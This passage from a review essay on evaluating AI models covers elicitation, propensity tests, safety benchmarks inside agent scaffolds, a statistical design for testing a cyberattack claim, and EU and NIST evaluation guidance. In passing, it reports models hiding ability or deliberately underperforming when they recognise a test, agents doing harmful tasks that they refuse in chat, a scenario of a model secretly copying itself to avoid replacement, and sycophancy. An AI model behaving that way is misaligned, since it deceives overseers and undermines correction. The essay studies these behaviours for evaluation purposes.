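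Including size did improve the fit by AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Kearns also predicted the best models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error. About 70% of the difference came from one task, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

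The study tested thousands of models, all in the same way. For each question, the software counted the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The results therefore don't show how elicitation affects scores.

### Two abilities in planning

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning problems. Depending on the condition, the same weights answered directly, reasoned in writing first, or worked in an agent scaffold where they could keep notes in files. The study treated each pairing of model and condition as a separate test taker with its own abilities.

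Some problems concern the next step, such as which actions are possible now, while others concern everything that could ever happen, such as naming an action that will never become possible. In one delivery problem of the second kind, a correct answer is unloading a plane at a place with no airport.

The analysis that Huang and colleagues prefer has two abilities, and success requires both:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − β₁) × σ(θ₂ − β₂)

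θ₁ stands for operational reasoning and θ₂ for structural enumeration. If the two parts are 0.9 and 0.2, their product gives an 18% chance of success, and no improvement in θ₁ can raise it above 20%. This formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. θ₁ rose with model size and with written reasoning, while θ₂ hardly changed with size and was slightly lower with written reasoning.

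The evidence for exactly two abilities, neither of which can make up for the other, is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared this model with one where the abilities can compensate for each other, but they added θ₁ and θ₂ for every item. That sum is one number, so the second model is the one-ability model with extra parameters. A fairer comparison would let different items depend on the two abilities in different proportions. BIC, one of their criteria, favours two abilities only because of an unusual sample size. The published values imply that it was nine, the number of models, although the analysis had 27 test takers. With 27, BIC would favour a single ability. Held-out accuracy doesn't depend on the sample size used for BIC, but it was highest with four abilities, at 86.3%.

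The experiments with extra help are more informative. Qwen3.5-27B received a list, produced by a planning program, of everything that could be reached in a problem. Its accuracy on one reachability task rose from 55% to 70%, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference and a false list lowered accuracy. The correct list raised the model's θ₂ without clearly changing θ₁. When the model had to write its own program to produce such lists, θ₂ fell.

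Huang and colleagues conclude that only the source of the list affects θ₂. But a general procedure in which the model reviewed its earlier failures raised θ₂ about as much as the list did, and raised θ₁ too. The list clearly helped on only one of its three target tasks, and accuracy on the hardest stayed near 10%.

The study still partly answers the problem of Einstein's shoes. For operational reasoning, written reasoning moves a model in the same direction as extra size, so one dimension may describe both. But the list raises θ₂, which size hardly affects. A single scale based on the differences between large and small models would mostly track θ₁ and could miss the list's effect. The analysis also assumes that each problem is equally hard in all three conditions, so it can't test that assumption.

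### Four replies

The simplest reply is to accept the argument and say that ability belongs to the whole configuration. Only a configuration answers questions, and examiners don't take human examinees apart either. If ability does belong to the configuration, one θ should describe it on new items of the same kind, and another team should be able to rebuild it and get the same θ. If either prediction failed, that would count against the reply. It is also hard to explain on this view why results carry over between configurations. Ge and colleagues predicted results for new pairings of model and scaffold quite well, partly from how the same model had done in other scaffolds. And if changing even a comma in the prompt creates a new examinee, the reply faces the objection to operationalism, because no two tests would measure the same ability.

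Another reply is that a model's ability could be the ceiling it reaches under permitted elicitation, which is close to the conditional analysis of ability. An optician similarly tries different lenses before deciding how well someone can see, and doesn't conclude from a blurred chart that eyesight isn't a property of the eyes. On this view, scores should rise with more elicitation and then level off, and separate teams should reach about the same ceiling. The password-locked models fit this fairly well, since a few good demonstrations recovered most of their hidden performance. Evidence against the reply would be scores that kept rising without levelling off, or competent teams that kept reaching different ceilings. All six models in AISI's study were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. The best method may also differ from task to task, in which case no single system would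 reach every ceiling and the ceilings wouldn't fit on one scale.

Ability may instead be a function of model, method and budget. The function would be a stable property of the weights even though its values depend on the conditions, just as the curve relating steel's strength to temperature is a stable property of the steel. This reply is useful if the function is regular enough for a few measurements to predict the rest. With 10 prompts, 7 scaffolds and 4 budgets, a model has 280 possible configurations, but if the effects add up, 19 numbers describe them all. If evaluators had to measure all 280, the function would be no more than a table of results. The evidence so far is mixed but mostly encouraging. In *Harness-Bench*, most pairings scored roughly what their parts predicted, though a few were far off. This reply also covers the other two, since fixing the method and budget gives the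 ability of one configuration, and taking the highest permitted value gives the ceiling.

An instrumentalist can use θ as a summary for prediction without saying what it belongs to. The summary then has to predict new results better than simpler measures do, such as a model's size or one good benchmark. It has done well so far. Ho and colleagues' scale predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark, and in Kearns's study, predictions from size alone had about three times the error of predictions from latent abilities.

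Borsboom and colleagues object that an instrumentalist can't explain why the predictions work. The missing explanation hardly matters to a company choosing between two models in a scaffold it already uses. It matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, who has to predict what attackers will achieve with methods nobody has tried yet. A summary that worked under past methods gives little reason for confidence about new ones, unless something about the weights explains why it worked.

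## Tendencies and safety properties of models and agents

Almost any agent with an email tool could forward a confidential message to a stranger, so someone who lets an agent manage her email mainly needs to know whether it will. Researchers call a tendency to behave in a particular way a propensity. Tests of social bias, flattery and willingness to help with crimes are meant to measure propensities.

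### Maximum and typical performance

Occupational psychologists make a similar distinction between what people can do and what they usually do. Lee Cronbach drew it for tests in 1960, and Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended it to job performance in 1988. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. They show their typical performance when they are largely unaware of being observed and have no such instruction, and when the observer averages their work over a long period.

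In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had 138 people look up prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half, partly under maximum-performance conditions. Under those conditions, people tried harder, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how much effort they chose to make. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008), tests of ability and tests of motivation formed separate factors with a correlation of 0.44, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

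The distinction between what a language model can do and what it tends to do applies even if the model has no motivation. A tendency is how likely the model is to attempt something, which depends on its training, system prompt and scaffold. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on a biology test because it refused to answer, which reflects what the released model usually does. It scored high after further training, which reflects what someone could make its weights do.

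Evaluators should test the best-elicited examinee when the claim is about maximum performance. When it is about typical performance, they should test the configuration that people will use, because elicitation can change the tendency being measured. For example, a prompt that urges an agent to be bold may help it solve harder problems, but it would spoil a measurement of how much risk the agent normally takes.

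The situations matter as well as the configuration. If w(s) is the share of situation s in actual use and c is the configuration, then

rate of a behaviour = Σₛ w(s) · P(behaviour | s, c)

Suppose an email agent leaks confidential information in 0.1% of ordinary tasks, but in 20% of tasks where a stranger pretends to be the boss. The same agent would have an overall leak rate of about 0.3% at a company where 1% of tasks involve this impersonation, and about 2.1% at a company where 10% do.

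Being knowingly observed is one of the conditions that bring out people's maximum performance. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave differently than it would in use, in which case the evaluator has tested a different examinee from the one customers get.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. In one question from the TrustLLM test, the model is a babysitter and can either expose the child to a potentially lethal substance or keep it safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers don't establish how an agent built on the same model will behave. That inference requires assuming that the answers carry over to the model inside a scaffold, and that behaviour in some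 situations carries over to others. The paper focuses on the first assumption and gives four differences that make it doubtful.

A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those an agent would receive. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. A real agent at the same company would see a cheerful email about an update among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. It would have to infer that the update meant its replacement and that it could copy itself.

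The outputs differ too. The questionnaire takes a yes or no answer, while an agent acts through many small commands. Each command may look harmless, such as copying a file or opening a connection to another computer.

An agent also interacts with its surroundings over many steps, and its early mistakes can lead to later ones. People who want to misuse it can keep pressing it over a long conversation, which often succeeds where a single request fails. A questionnaire usually records only one answer, so it can miss both problems.

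The last difference is in internal processing. A scaffold may prompt the model to plan, give it a memory and have it reason before it acts, which could make its behaviour better or worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a training method that made models safer by having them reason about written safety rules before answering.

Some of their evidence is about ability, such as a scaffold that raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. That is weak evidence about tendencies, because an agent can get better at puzzles without becoming more or less honest. Two other results they cite are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even when nobody tries to trick them. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training from human feedback to a model that already behaved badly, and it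 then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and leave open whether the assumption about scaffolds is true. They accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat, where the deployed product also answers in text.

### Tendencies that might carry over

A defender of questionnaires can reply that the bare model and the agent have the same weights, so some dispositions may show up in both. For example, a model that answers questions cautiously might also act cautiously as an agent.

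Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer some support. They treat a tendency as a latent quantity θ, like ability in the Rasch model, except that having more of it isn't always better. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a timid model and a reckless one will both choose badly. Each item therefore has a band of suitable values, from b₁ to b₂:

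P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

They set A so that the probability of success is 1 in the middle of the band, and a so that it is about one half at the edges. The band for this choice runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. A model at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about half the time, and, with a ≈ 1.65, one at 2 succeeds about 17% of the time.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme on four tendencies, including risk aversion. Estimates of θ from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to 28 tendencies. It also cites earlier work in which personalities induced in language models carried over to other tasks.

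This shows that a tendency can carry over from one set of questions to another, but not that it carries over from questions to an agent's actions. The tendencies also came from prompts, so the results provide little evidence about a model's default tendencies or about what happens when a scaffold supplies a different prompt. The scale for the new battery is still rough. When a second language model judged which band each item called for, it chose the exact band intended for 30.5% of items, though it was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

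Another possibility is that models can predict their own behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can report that they write it, without being trained to report this. But to predict its conduct as an agent, a model would need to imagine a scaffold and a situation that the question barely describes, and then report the result honestly. People aren't reliable at this either. In one study that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, people's answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did when they faced a real one.

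The most direct evidence would come from giving the same models both a questionnaire and realistic agent tasks in several scaffolds. If the models with the worst answers also behaved worst as agents, the questionnaire would be measuring something useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest checking whether the test detects a bad tendency that developers have deliberately trained into models. Even if the questionnaire and the agent tasks ranked the models identically, a company could not tell from the ranking how often any of them would misbehave.

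### Safety benchmarks inside scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scores on existing safety benchmarks survive a change of scaffold. The study has 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Its four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to believe, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. These are the pooled results, with changes calculated before rounding:

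| Condition | How the model answers | Safe answers (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | In a single call | 75.9 | |
| ReAct | With a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt | 75.1 | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0 | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls answer parts of the question, and a final call combines them | 68.6 | −7.3 |

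Gringras decided in advance to count a scaffold as equivalent to direct calls if the difference in score was reliably within 2 points. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met this standard. Map-reduce did not, as the 95% interval for its difference from direct calls was −8.1 to −6.4 points. Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, but map-reduce still lowered the score by 5.6 points when that model is excluded.

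The other two scaffolds were equivalent to direct calls only on average. The multi-agent scaffold raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, probably because a critic looking for bias made the models too ready to say that the answer couldn't be determined. The ReAct result has a simpler explanation than robust safety. The scaffold calls the model again only if the model uses a tool, which it did in just 24% of the runs with records. The other runs were nearly the same as direct calls.

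These results also don't address Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument. The scaffolds changed how the models processed each question, but the models were still only answering short benchmark items. None of them had access to an inbox, a company's files or anything else they could damage.

### How map-reduce changed the questions

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. In map-reduce, the model breaks a question into smaller ones, and each worker (a separate call to the same model) receives only its own part. The final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original inputs contained markers for answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs did. Most workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to options the workers had not received.

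Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The added instruction may account for some of the recovery.

Much of the drop on these two benchmarks therefore probably comes from a change in the test, not from models becoming less truthful or more biased. The lower score is still accurate for anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through this scaffold. Few customers do, but a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose an instruction that matters to them, such as not to contact a client.

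A separate experiment measured the effect of the format itself. Five models answered 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisted) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

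These differences of about 5 to 20 points reflect changes in both question format and scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. They still show how much a published score can depend on the procedure. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy better than Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1% vs. 42.1%), but Opus did better in open-ended form (75.0% vs. 60.0%).

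The same experiment included a scaffold that split the work among several calls but gave each call the full question. With this scaffold, the models gave as many good multiple-choice answers as in direct calls, 772 out of 1,100, and nearly as many good open-ended answers, 837 compared with 843.

### Sycophancy and the composite score

Map-reduce barely changed the average score for sycophancy, which rose by 0.4 points. But Opus 4.6 went from resisting the user's opinion 49.0% of the time to 32.2%, a fall of 16.8 points, while Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. (This part of the study covers five models. Gringras excluded the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, because the provider had actually served Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

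How the models split the questions may partly explain this. About half of Opus's sets of smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with about a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user in 18.7% of cases when its smaller questions mentioned these and 46.0% when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the original questions that led to such mentions may have been harder to resist anyway.

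Gringras also used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably one overall safety score would rank the models across other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate, based on only five models, was 0.251 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The score could therefore be worthless or quite good, so the data give no basis for using it to approve or block a release. They also don't prove that every composite score is useless. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rises to 0.58, though the interval is still very wide.

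The main obstacle was that models ranked differently on different benchmarks, which accounted for about 59% of the variance in the analysis. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the reliability to about 0.51.

Results for a single configuration can be much more precise. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, Opus's fall of 16.8 points over 500 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. A company planning to run Opus 4.6 in this scaffold would have good reason to worry about sycophancy on questions like these, whatever the composite score was.

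## Matching the examinee to the claim

The table gives the examinee for six common claims, with the evidence that each claim needs and the usual mistake.

| Claim | Examinee | Evidence it needs | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent product will do our work | The product as sold, at the settings the buyer will use | Its final answers on a sample of the buyer's own tasks | Relying on a leaderboard score for the underlying model |
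| Model A is better than model B | Each model in the scaffold its users will have or, for a claim about weights, in several shared scaffolds | The same tasks, equal budgets in a stated unit and similar elicitation effort | Comparing published scores from different scaffolds |
| AI has improved since 2024 | Models in one fixed configuration, or the best agent available each year | Reruns of old models whenever the setup changes | Crediting models with gains from a new scaffold or a larger budget |
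| This model cannot do X | The model with the best elicitation and largest budget a stated actor could manage | Failure under every permitted method, on tasks known to be solvable | Stopping at the first configuration that fails |
| These weights are safe to release | The weights, after any training a stated actor could afford | Tests after fine-tuning that removes refusals and adds specialist data | Testing only the released chat model |
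| Language models can reason by analogy | The weights, without aids that supply the skill | Success once auxiliary demands are gone, with controls for shortcuts | Treating one prompt's failure, or a scaffold's success, as a fact about the model |

A claim about progress can be tested on either of two examinees, and each has a drawback. A fixed configuration keeps the software constant, but an agent loop written in 2024 may not suit newer models. Testing the best agent of each year avoids this problem, but the scores then also reflect the work of scaffold engineers.

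Suppose an old model scored 40% in an old scaffold and a new model scores 70% in a new one. If the old model scores 55% in the new scaffold, the new scaffold accounts for 15 of the 30 points. But if the new model scores 50% in the old scaffold, the new scaffold adds 20 points to that model's score. Publishing all four scores lets readers make both comparisons.

### A cyber task for an actor with $10,000

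One possible claim is that a model, M, cannot break into small companies' networks for an actor with $10,000. If "cannot" means never, no amount of testing can establish this. The claim also leaves out the actor's skill, time and starting point.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) describes one type of attacker as having the skills of about ten experienced professionals, several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. The Code uses this description for attempts to steal a model's weights, but a claim about misuse needs the same kinds of detail about the actor's skill, time, money and access.

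A testable version could specify an actor who has $10,000 per target, one experienced security professional and four weeks, and who uses M through its public interface at today's prices. The claim would be that this actor would gain administrator control of fewer than 5% of networks of a kind the evaluator describes. Each network might have 20 office computers running common software and nobody watching for intruders, and the attacker might start with access to one computer.

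The examinee consists of M, the money, and the scaffold and prompts that this professional could find or write. The prompts, scaffold, tools and division of the money may vary, but M's weights are fixed unless its provider sells fine-tuning. The examinee also includes M's safeguards, but it is easier to test a version without them first. If that version fails, the public one should fail too, so the evaluator doesn't have to look for ways around the safeguards. If it succeeds, the evaluator has to test the public version.

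Suppose the actor spends $2,000 on preparation and $8,000 on attempts that cost $200 each. That pays for 40 attempts, and the attacker can see whether each one worked. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of breaking into a given network is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An evaluator who made only five attempts on that network would see no success about 95% of the time. The evaluation therefore has to run full campaigns of up to 40 attempts, with a different network for each campaign. If the true success rate per campaign were 5% or more, the chance that all 59 campaigns would fail would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 failures would support the claim with 95% confidence, and the attempts would cost $472,000.

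Seven or more successes in the 59 campaigns would be good evidence that the claim is false. Between one and six would leave it undecided. To support the claim at the same confidence with one success, the evaluator would have had to plan 93 campaigns.

The evaluators should develop their prompts and scaffold on other networks and stop changing them before the 59 campaigns begin. They may spend more than $2,000 on this development, since a real attacker might find a good method sooner or download one. But if M succeeds, they have to check that the actor could have afforded the method.

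M may fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. A simulated network may have no way in, so a professional should break into each one first. M may also refuse, a tool may break, or M may recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Success can also mislead if someone left a password in a file or published a solution to the same network. Evaluators have to read the records to check for most of these problems.

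Simulated networks are also imperfect substitutes for real companies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results clearly carried over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may be unable to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties. Their review is about AI escaping human control, but evaluators of cyberattacks face a similar limit because they cannot attack unsuspecting companies as a test.

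The claim also expires. If M's price halves, $8,000 buys 80 attempts, and a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 55% chance per network.

### The same model and a different claim

Suppose a security firm wants to know whether a product built on M will help its staff find weaknesses before criminals do. M's weights and the simulated networks can stay the same, but most other entries change.

| Entry | "M cannot do this for an actor with $10,000" | "This product will help our security staff" |
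|---|---|---|
| Weights and networks | M, on simulated small-company networks | Unchanged |
| Examinee | M with the actor's scaffold and budget | Staff working with the product as sold, safeguards included |
| What may vary | Prompts, scaffold, tools, division of the money | Staff, and how each person uses the product |
| Budget | $10,000 per network and four weeks | The licence fee and a normal working day |
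| Elicitation allowed | Anything the professional could do in four weeks | The training the firm will give its staff |
| Alternative explanations | Unsolvable networks, refusals, broken tools, holding back | Practice, enthusiasm for a new tool, easier networks in one condition |
| Defeating result | Seven or more successes in 59 campaigns | Staff do no better than without it, or false alarms waste more time than it saves |

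The firm's claim is about typical performance, comparing staff who have the product with staff who don't. Suppose 12 people each inspect some networks with the product and some without, in random order, and the share of weaknesses they find is on average 10 percentage points higher with it. If the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average gain is 15/√12, or 4.3 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If those 12 people are the firm's entire staff, testing more networks would be more useful than recruiting more people.

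One of the two claims can easily be true while the other is false. If M succeeds in one attempt out of 40, an attacker with 40 attempts has a 64% chance of getting in, but an employee who runs the product once per network would nearly always see it fail. M could also fail all 59 campaigns and still help staff by explaining logs or drafting reports.

Official guidance on this second kind of study is just beginning to appear. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first draft from the US standards agency, open for comment until 22 February. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is the improvement that people get from using it.)

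### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. Providers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, but providers who sign it also agree to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when it runs.

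The Code also defines "model" broadly. One model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so an agent with tools can count as a version of the model. A risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. When a provider compares two models, however, "model" means a single version.

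Providers have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computation. The elicitation has to match both what relevant misusers could achieve and how customers are expected to use the model. These requirements can call for different examinees, because an attacker may train away a model's refusals, while customers use the model with its refusals intact and a polished scaffold.

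The Code's definition of elicitation is less helpful for measuring tendencies. It covers work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" so that evaluators can measure their full range. This can help evaluators find out how deceptive a model can become, but it won't show how often the model deceives people in ordinary use.

The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and evaluators must also have the computation and engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. The provider sends a report to the EU's AI Office, though the public may see only a summary. The report has to describe how evaluators elicited the model's capabilities, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would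 fail. If new tools, more computation or new integrations materially undermine that case, the provider has to update the report.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

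Martino Lena objects that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions in their own right, and proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. The Code partly meets this objection, because signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but outside readers have no right to see these records.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial draft of guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST has apparently not issued a final version, and following the guidance would be voluntary. The draft covers language models and agents. Under the draft, evaluators first define their objective and select benchmarks, then implement and run the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. Starting with the objective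 should make it harder to run a convenient benchmark and find a claim for it afterwards.

The guidance from the international network of government institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out agent evaluations. It refers readers to the NIST draft and a METR protocol, among other documents, for questions about agents' reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes (the closed environments in which agents run).

### What to publish with a score

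*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had published a result, the outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the study's software didn't collect.

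Readers can seldom make up for this by comparing sources, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Model Cards describe a model, BenchmarkCards describe a benchmark, and Inspect and Every Eval Ever record the details of a run. Evaluation Cards, a later proposal, combine all three. Software fills in most of each card from existing sources, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand.

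A card also traces a score to a precise test. For example, it traces the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on a subset called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The path has five levels, all of which describe the test: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a split and a metric. The check for missing settings mainly covers temperature, top_p, the token limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. These suit a prompted model but would not identify an agent's scaffold or tools.

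A minimum list for any examinee would be:

- the claim, and the examinee in one sentence
- the exact model version, the provider that served it, the dates of the runs, and whether safeguards were on
- the system prompt, question template, decoding settings and reasoning effort
- the scaffold and its version, the tools, internet access, and any memory kept between tasks
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and the average amount used
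- the number of attempts, any feedback between them, and who or what chose the final answer
- the elicitation methods tried, the effort spent on each model, and the tasks used to choose between them
- the benchmark version, any tasks left out, and the scoring rule
- how refusals, crashes and unfinished runs affected the score
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and which sources of variation the error bars include
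- the result for each task, with a random sample of full records where publishing them is safe

Most of these facts are already in the evaluator's code and logs, so publishing them takes little effort. The elicitation history is an exception, because someone has to record it during the work. For dangerous abilities, the evaluator may have to share some of the details only with a regulator.

### Which runs to pay for first

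Three models, four scaffolds and three budgets make 36 combinations. Running each combination five times on each of 100 tasks takes 18,000 runs, which cost $90,000 at $5 per run.

Scoring long runs at earlier cutoffs removes the need for separate runs at the smaller budgets and leaves 12 cells. It saves less money than it seems to, because the remaining long runs are the most expensive. If the budgets are 1, 3 and 10 million tokens and every run uses its full budget, this saves 4 million of 14 million tokens, or 29%.

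If the contributions of model and scaffold add up, six of the 12 cells are enough to estimate the differences. The evaluator can run all three models in one shared scaffold, then one of the models in the other three scaffolds. But these six cells can't show whether the contributions do add up. If there is money for more cells, it makes sense to start with the pairings where that is most doubtful, such as a model in its own developer's scaffold.

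The best starting point depends on the claim:

| Claim | Run first | Add next |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an agent product | Each shortlisted product, at its normal settings, on the buyer's tasks | More of the buyer's tasks |
| Comparing two models | Both in one shared scaffold, and each in its developer's | A second shared scaffold |
| Tracking progress | One old and one new model, each in the old and the new setup | Models released in between |
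| Ruling out an ability | The strongest known elicitation at the full budget | Other strong methods, if that one fails |
| Releasing weights | A version fine-tuned against refusals and on specialist data | The same training for open models already available |
| A claim about cognition | The task with and without the disputed aid, and a test of the auxiliary skill alone | Other prompts, then other models |

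Starting with the strongest method can save a lot of money when the aim is to rule something out. If M broke into three of the first five networks, the evaluator could drop the claim that the rate is below 5% after spending at most $40,000 on attempts. If a weak scaffold had failed on the same five networks, the evaluator would have had almost no evidence either way.

For an average score, new tasks are usually a better purchase than repeated runs. With t tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the average is

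V_task/t + V_run/(t·r)

where V_task is the variance in success rates between tasks and V_run is the variance between runs of the same task. Suppose these are 0.15 and 0.10, and there is money for 500 runs. With 100 tasks run five times each, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. With 500 tasks run once each, it is 2.2. Repeated runs are still necessary when the claim is about reliability, or about whether a scaffold helps on some tasks more than others.

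A small pilot with two or three runs per task can provide rough estimates of both variances. A second NIST report, AI 800-3, describes a way to estimate them using generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes relatives of the Rasch model, and applies it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method separates the sources of variation and often estimates uncertainty more precisely than simpler techniques. If most of the variation in the pilot comes from tasks, the evaluator should spend the remaining money on new tasks. If most comes from scaffolds, the evaluator should test more scaffolds before adding tasks, or limit the claim to the scaffold already tested.
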